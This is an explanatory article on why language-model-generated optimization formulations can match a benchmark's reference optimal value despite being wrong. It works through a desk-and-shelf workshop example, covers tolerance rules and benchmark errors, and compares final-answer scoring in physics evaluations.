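# Right Answers from Wrong Mathematical Models: Causes and Detection

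## Optimization models and how their answers are scored

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best choice within a set of limits. Airlines use it to assign crews, power companies to decide which plants to run each hour, and factories to plan production. To use it, someone must first write the problem in mathematical form, as an optimization model (or formulation). A program called a solver then computes the best choice. Solvers do this very well, but people who can write the models are harder to find. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll of people who use Gurobi, a commercial solver, in which 81% held advanced degrees and nearly half had specialized in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to such decisions.

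Researchers have tried using language models to write optimization models. The language model, or generator, takes a description in ordinary words and produces an optimization model and the code to solve it. Most tests then check only whether the best value the solver finds equals a reference value. A wrong optimization model can pass such a test, and researchers are increasingly studying how often this happens and what kind of check would catch it.

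### A workshop with two products

Suppose a workshop makes desks and shelves. A desk earns a profit of 3 and a shelf a profit of 2. Every piece takes one unit of labour, and the workshop has 4 units. A desk takes one unit of paint and a shelf takes three, out of a stock of 9. Customers will buy at most 3 desks, and the workshop can sell only whole pieces. How many of each should it make to earn the most profit?

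With x for the number of desks and y for the number of shelves, the model is:

- maximize 3x + 2y
- labour: x + y ≤ 4
- paint: x + 3y ≤ 9
- desk limit: x ≤ 3
- x and y are whole numbers, zero or more

The decision variables are x and y, the quantities the workshop can choose. The expression to maximize is the objective, and the remaining lines are the constraints. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The best of the twelve feasible plans here, 3 desks and 1 shelf, is the optimal plan, and its profit of 11 is the optimal value. The second-best plan, 2 desks and 2 shelves, earns 10. Most tests check only the optimal value, not the plan.

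In the best plan, the workshop uses all 4 units of labour and sells as many desks as it can, so the labour constraint and the desk limit are binding. The paint constraint is slack because the plan uses only 6 of the 9 units.

The objective and constraints are linear, meaning that they only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. If fractions of a desk made sense, the workshop's model would be a linear program. Instead, it is a mixed-integer program, a linear model in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers.

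The same problem can be written in different ways. Textbooks often put every model into one standard form, which Xiao and colleagues also use: minimize f(x) subject to constraints of the type g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0. The workshop problem fits that form once the objective becomes "minimize −3x − 2y" and the labour constraint becomes x + y − 4 ≤ 0. A model is faithful if it states the problem described, whatever its notation.

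Next month the workshop will face the same problem with different prices and a different delivery of paint, so it can keep the model and change the numbers. Xiao and colleagues distinguish an abstract model, which has symbols in place of the numbers, from a concrete model, or instance, which has the numbers filled in. *OptMATH* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between a "mathematical formulation" and "problem data". This matters for scoring because a reference value such as 11 applies to only one instance.

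### From text to number

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling*, describe the usual sequence of steps in its simplest version. They built MAMO, a benchmark of word problems in optimization and differential equations. For an optimization problem, the generator receives the text and three worked examples, and writes the model as an LP file, a plain-text format that solvers read directly. The solver computes the optimal value, and a script compares that value with the reference. An LP file for the workshop would run as follows:

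```
Maximize
 profit: 3 x + 2 y
Subject To
 labour: x + y <= 4
 paint: x + 3 y <= 9
Bounds
 0 <= x <= 3
 y >= 0
Generals
 x
 y
End
```

The "Generals" section lists the variables that must be whole numbers. Without it, the solver also allows fractional numbers of desks.

Other tests ask for a program instead of a file. In *OptiBench Meets ReSocratic* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes Python code that calls a solver, an interpreter runs the code, and the language model then picks the requested figures out of the printed output. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), which trains generators with feedback from a solver, prompts for an analysis of the problem, then a model in mathematical notation, then the Python code. Such a response contains the model in both notation and code, and the two versions may differ.

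A solver does not always return an optimal value. It may run out of time, or it may report that the model is infeasible (no plan satisfies all the constraints) or unbounded (the objective can improve without limit). *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026), another paper on training generators, scores all these outcomes as incorrect, along with missing code, crashes and non-numeric output.

### Answer matching

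Answer matching counts an optimization model as correct when its optimal value equals the reference value within a small numerical tolerance. Papers call this execution accuracy, or simply accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trace it to school-type word problems, where a language model gives a final answer and the grader compares it with the key. Chain-of-Experts, an early system of cooperating language models, applied the method to optimization by running a solver on the generated model and then comparing the result with the reference. The method is popular largely because it is easy to run and doesn't depend on notation.

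Some tolerance is necessary because solvers round. Write z for the value obtained and z* for the reference. Lu and colleagues accept the answer when

|z − z*| / (|z*| + 1) < 10⁻⁶.

The added 1 keeps the ratio defined when the reference is zero. *Beyond Verified Answers* uses the same formula, and *Solver-Informed RL* uses it without the 1. MAMO uses a looser rule, which accepts either a relative gap below 10⁻⁴ or an absolute gap smaller than one unit in the last decimal place of the reference, with the absolute gap capped at 0.01. *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) uses a much looser rule still, accepting any answer within 1% of the reference optimum.

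| Rule | Largest gap accepted when the reference is 11 | Largest gap accepted when the reference is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, with the added 1 | 0.000012 | about 1 |
| MAMO | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 10,000 |

The choice of rule makes no difference for the workshop, because every feasible plan earns a whole number and each rule accepts only 11. For a distribution network that costs a million, the 1% rule would accept a model that left out a fee of 8,000. Scores seem less sensitive to the choice of tolerance in the middle of the range. When Huang and colleagues rescored GPT-4o while widening the absolute part of their tolerance up to ninefold, its accuracy on MAMO's optimization problems stayed at 87.27% on the easy set and 22.75% on the complex set, and only its accuracy on the differential equations changed.

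A second kind of leniency concerns whole numbers. Problem texts do not always make clear whether a quantity can be fractional, so Lu and colleagues pass a generator if the optimum under either reading matches the reference. *Solver-Informed RL* also ignores errors in variable type, on the ground that the variables affected mostly represent time or something similar. That is reasonable for hours of machine time, but it could excuse a real mistake if the variable is a number of desks. Huang and colleagues list the failure to recognize variable types among the most common modelling errors.

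Much of the field's evidence comes from four benchmarks that researchers score in this way.

- **NLP4LP** takes its problems from optimization textbooks and lecture notes. According to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026), each item has a description, sample data and an optimal value, which comes from the textbook's solution or from solving the problem by hand. Published counts vary a good deal: *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 52 to 355 problems.
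- **MAMO** has 652 easy and 211 complex optimization problems, besides 346 on differential equations.
- **IndustryOR** has 100 problems from industry. The dataset's page, Hugging Face's *IndustryOR*, lists five problem types, nonlinear ones among them, and three levels of difficulty. *OptSkills* (2026) spells out the scoring rule: the optimal value from the executed code must match the reference.
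- **OptMATH-Bench**, which Lu and colleagues released with their training data, has 193 problems in its larger version. About two thirds are mixed-integer programs, and the texts are long.

Newer benchmarks have mostly added to the rule rather than replaced it. *OR-Space* (2026) gives an AI agent a workspace of documents, parameter files and existing code, and has it build, revise and explain models. It still scores building and revising mainly by comparing the objective value with a reference optimum, but it also reports the shares of runs that execute and that give feasible results. The 605 problems from Yang and colleagues require the values of the variables as well as the objective.

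### Right and wrong models, matching and differing answers

Answer matching checks only whether an optimization model's answer matches the reference, not whether the model itself is right.

| | Answer matches the reference | Answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Right model** | Pass, deserved | Fail, undeserved |
| **Wrong model** | Pass, undeserved: a coincidental match | Fail, deserved |

If a generator omits the desk limit, the best plan under its model is 4 desks and no shelves, for a profit of 12, and the grader correctly fails it. If it omits the paint constraint instead, the best plan under the labour constraint and desk limit is still 3 desks and 1 shelf, for a profit of 11, so the grader passes a model that is missing a constraint. Checking the values of the variables would not reveal the error, because the plan is also unchanged.

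A coincidental match is a wrong model whose final answer equals the reference answer. Papers on mathematical reasoning often call this a "false positive", though that phrase also means a false alarm. People who use answer matching know this can happen. Lu and colleagues note that different problems can share an optimal value, and Huang and colleagues concede that a wrong model can reach the correct answer but consider it improbable.

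A correct model can also fail, usually because the reference answer is wrong. If whoever wrote the answer key forgot the desk limit, the answer is listed as 12 and the correct model is marked wrong. Xiao and colleagues had eleven experts look for errors in the benchmarks, with at least three confirming each case, and found faults in at least 21.7% of NLP4LP, 8.1% of MAMO's easy problems, 23.7% of its complex ones and 54% of IndustryOR. The faults included wrong reference values, contradictory descriptions and parameters that made the problem unsolvable. Researchers have since cleaned the sets in different ways. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) keeps 178 of NLP4LP's 269 problems after verification, while *Solver-Informed RL* corrects questions and answers in IndustryOR and keeps all 100. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may therefore be based on different problems.

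A faulty key can also cause a wrong model to be marked correct. With 12 as the reference, the generator that left out the desk limit passes, because the person who wrote the key left it out too.

### Errors in the model and errors in the code

So far the code has matched the model, but the two can differ. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, a system of language models that audits finished formulations, distinguish two requirements that must both be met for correctness: the model must represent the problem in the text, and the code must implement the model. Turning "exactly two" into "at most two" in the model violates the first requirement, and omitting one of the model's constraints from the code violates the second.

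Many code errors are easy to detect because they stop the solver. For example, an LP file must have a constraint's variables on the left, so the solver rejects the workshop's labour constraint if it is written as "x <= 4 - y", although this is mathematically the same as "x + y <= 4". Huang and colleagues added a repair step so that such errors would not count as bad modelling. In this step, a language model corrects a file's syntax without changing its logic. When GPT-4o repaired its own output, the share of its optimization files that ran rose from 92.9% to 97.9%, and its accuracy on the complex problems rose from 22.8% to 31.3%, so some of its apparent modelling failures had been syntax errors. But the repairs hardly changed the ranking of the language models that wrote the files, and o1-preview, whose files ran 97.8% of the time without repair, still solved only 36% of the complex problems.

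For this reason many papers report an execution rate, the share of programs that run, separately from accuracy. The gap between the two can be very wide. *Solver-Informed RL* gives these figures for its 7-billion-parameter generator:

| Benchmark | Programs that returned a valid result | Answers that matched |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO, complex | 97.2% | 62.1% |
| IndustryOR | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| OptMATH-Bench | 88.1% | 29.0% |

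On OptMATH-Bench, well over half of the responses ran but returned the wrong number. With weaker models, crashes are the main problem. In *MiniOpt* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote code that ran for 29% of NLP4LP problems, compared with 98% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

Other code errors produce no error message. Suppose the generator writes the workshop's model correctly, including the paint line, but leaves that line out of the program. The program still runs and returns 11. Only the code reaches the solver, so the workshop has in effect solved a wrong model, and a matching answer hides the omission just as it would if the line were missing from the written model.

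Automatic repair does little to fix a wrong model that runs without errors, because it usually starts from an error message. *COOPA* (2026) makes this point about LLMOPT, a fine-tuned generator that corrects itself over up to 12 rounds. LLMOPT bases its corrections on execution errors and solver logs, so such a model can go uncorrected through every round.

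## How a wrong model produces the right number

The model without the paint constraint is one of several wrong versions of the workshop model that return 11. The table lists four of them, each otherwise the same as the original.

| Error | Plan the solver returns | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paint constraint left out | 3 desks, 1 shelf | Admits two plans that need more paint than there is |
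| Fractions allowed | 3 desks, 1 shelf | Admits plans such as 2.5 desks and 1.5 shelves |
| "Exactly 4" units of labour instead of "at most 4" | 3 desks, 1 shelf | Excludes ten of the twelve feasible plans |
| Labour misread as 5, and a setup cost of 2 wrongly subtracted | 3 desks, 2 shelves | Admits one plan that needs too much labour, and puts every profit 2 too low |

The workshop's model can omit the paint constraint or the whole-number requirement and still give a maximum profit of 11. The profit 3x + 2y equals 2(x + y) + x. The labour constraint keeps x + y at 4 or below and the desk limit keeps x at 3 or below, so no plan, whole or fractional, can earn more than 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. Changing the labour constraint to "exactly 4" doesn't change the maximum either, because the best plan already uses all 4 units of labour.

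The two errors in the last row produce the right number but the wrong plan, whereas in the other three rows both are correct. With 5 units of labour, the workshop could make 3 desks and 2 shelves, which would use all 9 units of paint and earn 13. Subtracting a setup cost that doesn't exist reduces this to 11. The workshop has only 4 units of labour, so anyone who looked at the plan would notice that it can't be carried out.

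*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a logic solver, searching separately for plans that a model wrongly admits and plans that it wrongly excludes. A missing constraint can cause only the first kind of error, and an extra constraint only the second. Each kind has an exact condition under which the optimal value stays the same.

### Missing constraints

Suppose a generator omits one constraint and gets everything else right. Every feasible plan stays feasible, and others may become feasible, so the best profit cannot fall. Throughout their proofs in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) use the fact that a set of plans never has a better optimum than a larger set that contains it, whether or not the variables are whole numbers.

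If both models have an optimal plan, omitting a constraint leaves the optimal value unchanged exactly when some optimal plan of the looser model obeys the omitted constraint.

- Suppose an optimal plan of the looser model obeys the omitted constraint. Then it is also feasible in the right model, so the right model's value is at least as good. It cannot be better, because the looser model contains every plan of the right one. The two values are equal.
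- Suppose the two values are equal. Take any optimal plan of the right model. It is feasible in the looser model and achieves the looser model's best value, so it is optimal there too. And it obeys the omitted constraint, because it came from the right model.

*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives the example of another workshop, which has 100 hours of machine time. Each desk or bookshelf takes one hour. A desk earns $50 and a bookshelf $30, and customers will buy at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is 100 desks and no bookshelves, for $5,000. A model that leaves out the bookshelf limit gives the same plan and profit.

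This also happens with real output from language models. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) present OPT-Kraken, a system that repairs generated models. As a side check, they read 359 models written by the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash whose answers had matched the reference, and found four that were wrong. One of these, for an NLP4LP problem about packing goods in as few boxes as possible, left out the requirement to use at least 5 large boxes. An optimal plan used 20 small boxes and 6 large ones, which met the requirement anyway, so the answer of 26 boxes was correct.

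Some other errors also amount to omitting a constraint. For example, a model that allows fractions omits the constraint that x is a whole number. Its value is still right exactly when at least one of the model's best plans uses only whole numbers. In some families of problems, such as assigning workers to jobs one to one, such a plan always exists, so this error never affects the value.

The same goes for the error Li and colleagues describe, in which "exactly two" becomes "at most two". "Exactly two" sets both an upper and a lower limit, and the generator has dropped the lower one. If a higher number improves the objective, the solver will still reach two.

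#### Ties

A model that omits a constraint still gives the right optimal value if at least one of its optimal plans obeys that constraint. But a solver usually returns only one optimal plan, and if there are several, it may return one that breaks the constraint.

Suppose the workshop earned 2 on each desk, the same as on each shelf. The best profit would be 8, from either 3 desks and 1 shelf or 2 desks and 2 shelves. Without the paint constraint, the best profit is still 8, but 1 desk and 3 shelves would also earn it, and so would 4 shelves and no desks. If the solver returns the 4 shelves, the profit is correct but the plan is impossible, because it needs 12 units of paint and the workshop has 9.

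A grader could compare the plans as well as the profits. But when several plans tie for the best profit, this can reject a correct model, because the answer key might list 3 desks and 1 shelf while the model returns 2 of each. Checking whether the returned plan is feasible in a reference model would be better, but the grader would need to have a reference model.

### Slack constraints, and why whole numbers matter

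People often explain coincidental matches by saying that the missing constraint was slack. In a linear program, slackness is always enough to explain the match, because dropping a constraint that is slack at an optimal plan never changes the optimal value.

To see why, let P be an optimal plan of the right model that uses an amount u of some resource, where u is less than the limit b. Suppose that dropping the limit allowed a better plan Q. Q must use an amount w greater than b, or it would have been feasible before. Now consider the plan that lies a small fraction t of the way from P to Q.

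- The new plan obeys all the other constraints, since P and Q both obey them and the constraints are linear.
- It uses u + t(w − u) of the resource, which stays within the limit as long as t is at most (b − u)/(w − u). This is a positive number because P left some room.
- It earns more than P, because the profit rises in proportion to t.

So some feasible plan was better than P, which contradicts the assumption that P was optimal. The same argument holds if a generator drops all the constraints that are slack at P at once, since a small enough step still satisfies all of them. The optimal value stays the same, but the returned plan may change, as the example with ties shows.

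The argument fails for whole numbers, because a small step from one whole-number plan towards another usually gives fractions. For example, the largest whole number x that satisfies x ≤ 2.5 and x ≤ 5 is 2, which leaves the first limit slack by 0.5. Without that limit, the answer rises to 5. The same would happen in the workshop if it had 4.5 units of labour. The best plan would still use 4 units and earn 11, leaving half a unit unused, but omitting the labour constraint would raise the profit to 13.

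Answer matching can also miss the omission of a binding constraint. Suppose the workshop has 6 units of paint instead of 9. The best plan is still 3 desks and 1 shelf, but labour, paint and the desk limit are now all binding. A generator that leaves out only the paint constraint or only the labour constraint still gets 11. If it leaves out both, nothing limits the number of shelves and the model is unbounded. Whether answer matching detects one omission can therefore depend on whether the generator made another.

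A constraint can be slack without being redundant. It is redundant if the other constraints already imply it, and leaving it out is then no mistake, at least for that instance. A rule that the workshop can make at most 10 desks would be redundant, because the workshop has labour for only 4 pieces. Zhang and colleagues test for this by using the logic solver to look for a plan that obeys all the other constraints and violates the one in question. If no such plan exists, the constraint is redundant.

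The workshop's paint constraint has two such plans: 1 desk and 3 shelves, which needs 10 units of paint, and 4 shelves alone, which needs 12. So the paint constraint is slack at the best plan but still rules out other plans. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal likewise classify a model as a different problem if it drops constraints that were inactive at the observed optimum, even though the answer is the same.

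### Extra constraints and reversed ones

Adding a wrong constraint leaves the optimal value unchanged exactly when some optimal plan of the correct model satisfies that constraint. The proof is the same as for missing constraints, but with the two models' roles swapped, because the correct model is now the less constrained one.

Writing "exactly 4" for "at most 4" units of labour is an error of this kind, because it adds a requirement to use at least 4. The best plan already uses all 4 units, so the value stays at 11. In general, a generator can turn any binding "at most" into "exactly" without changing the answer. If it had made the same mistake with paint, which is slack, the plan would have had to use exactly 9 units. The only plan that does is 3 shelves and no desks, and its profit of 6 would have revealed the error.

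The same thing happens with "at least" in cost-minimization problems. A buyer who must meet a minimum usually has no reason to exceed it, so "exactly" gives the same cost. Li and Hai examined matching models for NL4OPT, a benchmark of short word problems, and found models that had turned minimum requirements into exact ones. These models became infeasible when the requirement was relaxed.

Requiring whole numbers can also be a mistake. *OptiMind* (2025), a paper on improving small language models at this task, pairs recurring mistakes with advice on how to avoid them. One entry covers formulations that restrict production quantities to whole numbers when the problem asks only for non-negative amounts within bounds. The paper warns that this can change the optimal value. It would not do so in the workshop problem, where the best plan is in whole numbers even when fractions are allowed.

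*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an extra constraint with a car maker. A sedan takes one hour of labour and earns 30, and an SUV takes two hours and earns 50. The generated model has a false limit of 40 cars in total. According to the paper, with 80 hours of labour the optimum in both models is 40 SUVs, for a revenue of 2,000. This is wrong, because the optimum in the correct model is 80 sedans, for 2,400, so answer matching would catch the false limit. The example works if an SUV earns at least 60, so that it earns at least as much per hour of labour as a sedan. Making 40 SUVs is then optimal in both models, and the two answers agree.

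In one of the four cases from Wu and colleagues, the model has a constraint that is too strict. The IndustryOR problem is about buying chairs, and a condition can trigger a minimum purchase of 10 chairs from supplier B. The generator encoded this as 10 orders, or 100 chairs. The cheapest plan buys only from supplier C, for 4,000, and never triggers the condition, so any number in place of the 10 would have given the same answer.

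Reversing an inequality, so that "at most" becomes "at least", is less likely to go unnoticed than omitting it. If omitting the limit would raise the best profit, then the best plan without the limit must exceed it. That plan satisfies the reversed constraint, so the reversed model gives the same inflated profit. A reversal can therefore go unnoticed only where an omission would too. Even then, the model without the limit must have an optimal plan that reaches or exceeds the limit.

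The workshop shows how much more demanding this is:

| Constraint | Profit if omitted | Profit if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 13 | 13 |
| Desk limit | 12 | 12 |
| Paint | 11 | 9 |

Omitting the paint constraint doesn't change the maximum profit, but reversing it forces the workshop to use at least 9 units of paint, which lowers the profit. Li and Hai saw the same pattern when they put errors into correct models. The optimal value stayed right after 42% of the omissions but only 5% of the reversals. Among the matching NL4OPT models, they also found one where a capacity was written as "at least" and the best plan happened to use the capacity exactly. The same would be true of the workshop if it had 6 units of paint.

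### Wrong numbers

A generator may write the right constraints but fill in the wrong data. The conditions above cover much of this, because raising a limit loosens the model and lowering one tightens it. The best plan in the workshop needs 6 units of paint, so any stock of 6 or more gives a profit of 11. The generator could misread the stock of 9 as 90 or 6 and still get that profit. It could also get it after misreading the 3 units of paint per shelf as any amount up to 6.

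In another IndustryOR case from Wu and colleagues, the task is to find the route through a network with the most bandwidth. A route's bandwidth is that of its lowest-bandwidth link, and a link can have different bandwidths in its two directions. The generator made the table of bandwidths symmetric, which gave some links the wrong value in the reverse direction. The best route, from A through C and D to E, uses none of the changed values, and the changes didn't create a better route, so the answer was 84 with either table. A user who later asked for the best route from E back to A would be relying on wrong bandwidths.

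Wrong numbers in the objective can also be harmless if they concern something the best plan doesn't use. In Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's workshop, which makes 100 desks and no bookshelves, a generator could misread the $30 profit on a bookshelf as any amount up to $50, and the best profit would still be $5,000. If the generator understates the profit on an unused product, or leaves it out completely, the best profit can't change, because the best plan earns as much as before and every other plan earns the same or less. Overstating the profit may change the answer by making the product worth producing. In a cost problem, leaving out a term may also change the answer, because it makes an unused option free and the solver may well start using it.

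#### Equal numbers

Some errors don't change the instance because two numbers are the same. In the original workshop, a desk and a shelf both take one unit of labour, so a generator that swaps their labour requirements still produces the right constraint. The profit on a desk, the desk limit and the paint needed for a shelf are all 3, so a program that reads the desk limit from the place where the desk's profit is stored would also build the right instance.

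Such an error is in the abstract model. Every line of the LP file would be correct, so even an expert reading it closely could find nothing wrong. Whether the model counts as wrong depends on what the workshop wants from it. It is fine for this month's plan, but if the workshop keeps the program and the profit on a desk rises to 5 next month, the program will also raise the desk limit to 5. Re-solving a model with changed data is one way to look for such errors.

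### Errors that cancel

The proofs above show that when a model has a single missing or extra constraint, a matching value means that at least one plan is optimal in both models. With two errors, the values can match even when no plan is optimal in both. In the workshop with 5 units of labour and a setup cost of 2, the wrong model's only optimal plan is 3 desks and 2 shelves, which is infeasible in the right model. The true best plan, 3 desks and 1 shelf, appears to earn 9.

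Subtracting a constant from the objective lowers every plan's profit equally, so it changes the optimal value but not the ranking of the plans, and it can offset an increase caused by another error. The extra unit of labour added 2 to the maximum profit by allowing one more shelf, and the false setup cost subtracted 2. If the setup cost had been 1 or 3, the answer would have been 12 or 10, and the grader would have failed the model.

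Cancellation requires two amounts to agree to within the grader's tolerance, while a missing slack constraint requires no such coincidence. Cancellation should therefore be rarer, particularly where the optimal value could be any of many numbers. None of the four cases from Wu and colleagues involves errors that cancel, though four cases are too few to conclude much from. Cancellation is probably more common in small textbook problems with small whole numbers, like the workshop, where different quantities often happen to be equal.

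### Constant objectives and penalties of zero

For some problems, the only question is whether a feasible plan exists. Modellers usually give the solver a constant objective, such as "minimize 0", which makes every feasible plan optimal with a value of 0. A generator can therefore add or drop constraints, or maximize instead of minimize, and its model will still return 0 as long as some plan remains feasible. In general, swapping maximize and minimize gives the same value only if every feasible plan has the same value.

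Wang and colleagues give the example of choosing which facilities to open within a budget so that every demand point is covered. Each point needs total coverage of at least 1, but the faulty model requires only 0.5. If both models are feasible, both return 0. The lower threshold is a real error if a facility can partly cover a point, say by 0.6. But if each facility covers a point either completely or not at all, the total is always a whole number, so "at least 0.5" means the same as "at least 1" and the supposedly faulty model is correct.

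A wrong model can also produce the right number when the objective is a sum of penalties. The last of the four cases from Wu and colleagues is an inventory problem from BWOR, another benchmark. Shortages and surpluses are supposed to carry penalties, but the generator reversed their signs in the equation that balances stock against demand, so unmet demand did not incur the shortage penalty. With the numbers in the problem, however, a plan can meet all the demand within capacity and incur no penalties. Penalties cannot be negative, so zero is the best possible value, and both the right and wrong models reach it. The error would start to matter in a month when the company could not meet demand.

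### Problems without a solution

A wrong model can also give the right answer when the correct model is infeasible. Wang and colleagues return to the car maker, which now has 10 hours of labour and must make at least 20 sedans, more than it can make in that time. A generator's model instead requires at least 5 sedans and 7 SUVs. These would take 19 hours, so the wrong model is infeasible too. If the grader accepts "infeasible" as the right answer, it passes a model with the wrong requirements.

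The scoring rule affects how easily this happens. Li and Hai score problems labelled "No Best Solution" as correct if the generated model is either infeasible or unbounded. A model for the car maker with no labour limit would therefore pass because its revenue could grow indefinitely, even though the real problem is that the company can't make enough cars. A grader can require the specific status, which would rule out this match but not the one with 5 sedans and 7 SUVs. It can also count every infeasible result as a failure, as *Beyond Verified Answers* does. This prevents all such matches, but it also fails correct models of problems that have no solution.

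### Loose tolerances

A loose tolerance can also let a wrong model pass. Suppose the workshop grows to a thousand times its size, with 9,000 units of paint, a desk limit of 3,000 and 4,000.5 units of labour. The best plan in whole pieces is 3,000 desks and 1,000 shelves, for a profit of 11,000. If the generator allows fractions, the solver uses the last half unit of labour to make half a shelf, and the profit is 11,001.

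The difference is about 0.009%. Li and Hai accept a relative difference of up to 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, and Wu and colleagues use the same tolerance, so the model with half a shelf would pass. It would fail at the stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Tightening the tolerance would not catch the other errors described here, because they produce values that match the reference exactly.

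## The case for scoring by the final answer

Researchers keep using answer matching, despite coincidental matches, because correct models take many forms and comparing those forms by hand takes expert time.

### One problem, many correct models

Wang and colleagues criticize answer matching but also explain why the field adopted it. Two people can model the same problem correctly with different variable names and a different structure, so a grader can't simply compare the text of the two models. The NL4OPT benchmark originally did something close to that. *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing whether two formulations are equivalent, reports that NL4OPT's scoring compared the objective and the constraints with the reference one by one. A correct model could fail because its constraints came in a different order. The optimal value doesn't depend on the order of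 the constraints, the names of the variables, or any auxiliary variables a modeller adds for convenience.

Correct models can differ far more than this. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about assigning departments to cities when communication between departments costs money. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote a model with 5,472 yes-or-no variables, while an expert's model had 288, and both gave the same optimal value. In another problem, many production blocks share a pool of labour. GPT-5.5's model is a maximization with ten variables per block, one for each way of running it. The expert's model is a minimization with no production variables, only one price for labour and one bound per block.

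The expert's model is the dual of GPT-5.5's. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that puts a price on each limit, and if the first has an optimal value, the dual has the same one. For the workshop, let a be the price of a unit of labour, b the price of a unit of paint, and c the price of permission to sell one more desk. The dual is:

- minimize 4a + 9b + 3c
- desks: a + b + c ≥ 3
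- shelves: a + 3b ≥ 2
- a, b and c are zero or more

The best prices are a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1, and the optimal value is 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11. The dual ignores the whole-number requirement, but the workshop's best profit is 11 with or without it. This model shares almost no lines with the original, yet answer matching still passes it. But the solver returns prices, and the workshop wanted to know how many desks to make. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore treat an optimal value as insufficient when the user needs the decisions themselves.

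### A label that is only a number

Problems are easy to prepare for answer matching because each needs only its text and a numerical answer. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) points to the high cost of the alternative in training, where each example comes with variable definitions, derivations and reference code.

The number can even come from a language model. To build its training data, *Solver-Informed RL* has a language model solve each problem in ten roles, such as "optimization analyst", and keeps the answer with the most agreement. The vote counts agreement on the optimal value, on whether to maximize or minimize, and on how many whole-number variables the mathematical model has. When a small language model made five attempts at each problem in OptMATH-Bench, this vote picked the right answer for 13.0% of the problems, compared with 5.7% for a vote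 on the optimal value alone. So a little information about the mathematical model's structure helped even a method that trains on final answers.

Once the label exists, a script can do the scoring. A solver needs only milliseconds for a typical word problem, and anyone who runs the same program on the same data should get the same value, within the tolerance. Nobody has to judge whether two models mean the same thing. *Solver-Informed RL* calls solvers "objective oracles" and compares them to Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

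The comparison with Lean is only partly right. Lean checks every step of a proof against a formal statement of the theorem. An optimization model is itself the formal statement, and the solver never compares it with the text of the problem, so only the reference value connects the test to the original problem.

### What the number catches

That connection does matter. Li, Huang and colleagues had 11 language models write programs for 561 problems, and compared the results with reference values that experts had reviewed:

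| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Solver did not report an optimal solution | 1,569 |
| Solver reported an optimal solution with the wrong value | 338 |
| Solver reported an optimal solution with the right value | 4,264 |

The solver reported 4,602 programs as optimal, but 338 of them (7.3%) had the wrong value. Without the reference values, the solver's status would not have distinguished these 338 from the others.

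Still, less than a fifth of the failures required the reference value to detect, and the solver's status alone revealed the rest. The reference value is needed to detect a larger share of failures when the generator is weaker or the problems are harder. For example, most programs from *Solver-Informed RL*'s generator on OptMATH-Bench ran but returned the wrong number.

The scores also show which kinds of problem generators get wrong most often. In the test by Li, Huang and colleagues, accuracy was 93.9% on problems that split into independent parts, but 27.3% on five problems designed for column generation, a technique that adds variables as the solver needs them. Answer matching also catches some kinds of error almost every time. When Li and Hai switched maximize and minimize in correct models, the value changed 99% of the time.

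### Final answers in theoretical physics

Some of the best evidence for scoring by the final answer comes from outside optimization. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less.

Physics has the same difficulty with notation as optimization, because the same formula can be written in many equivalent forms. A language model could judge whether two formulas agree, but it might make mistakes, so the team turned each answer into numbers that are hard to guess. For example, one question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The team added values for quantities such as the axion's speed and the material's refractive index, and asked for the rate at two axion masses.

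OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own code, got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Comparing numbers also exposed errors by the experts. Astra at first seemed to have gotten several more problems wrong, but when the team consulted the physicists who had supplied them, the physicists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right every time.

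Scoring by the final answer also exposed bad reasoning. On one problem, set in four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker systems used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them, and their answers were wrong.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is more sceptical because numerical agreement alone can't establish that an analytical argument is valid. But an unsound calculation is unlikely to produce the correct long decimal by luck. Most steps affect the final number, so a mistake in any of them will usually change it.

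This protection only partly carries over to optimization, because an optimal value may not depend on every constraint. Suppose the workshop earned 3.1417 on a desk and 2.0639 on a shelf. Nobody would guess the best profit, 11.489, but a model without the paint constraint would still return it. An answer that is hard to guess makes it much less likely that two errors cancel, but it doesn't expose a missing constraint that the best plan happens to satisfy.

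### Correct models that fail

Answer matching can also reject a correct model. Suppose a generator states the workshop's profits in cents. Its model gives the same plan, but the optimal value is 1,100 instead of 11, so the grader fails it. Zhai and colleagues regard this as a clear limitation, since rescaling a model is common and may reflect only a change of units. When Li and Hai doubled the objective in 326 correct models, the optimal value changed in about 95% of them, even though doubling the objective can't change which plan is best.

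The simplest remedy is to state the unit in the question, as Chandra and colleagues did when they asked for the axion rate in electronvolts. But it is hard to foresee every ambiguity. After their final runs, they found two problems that had left a convention unspecified, and their answer key had to allow for the different choices the AI systems had made.

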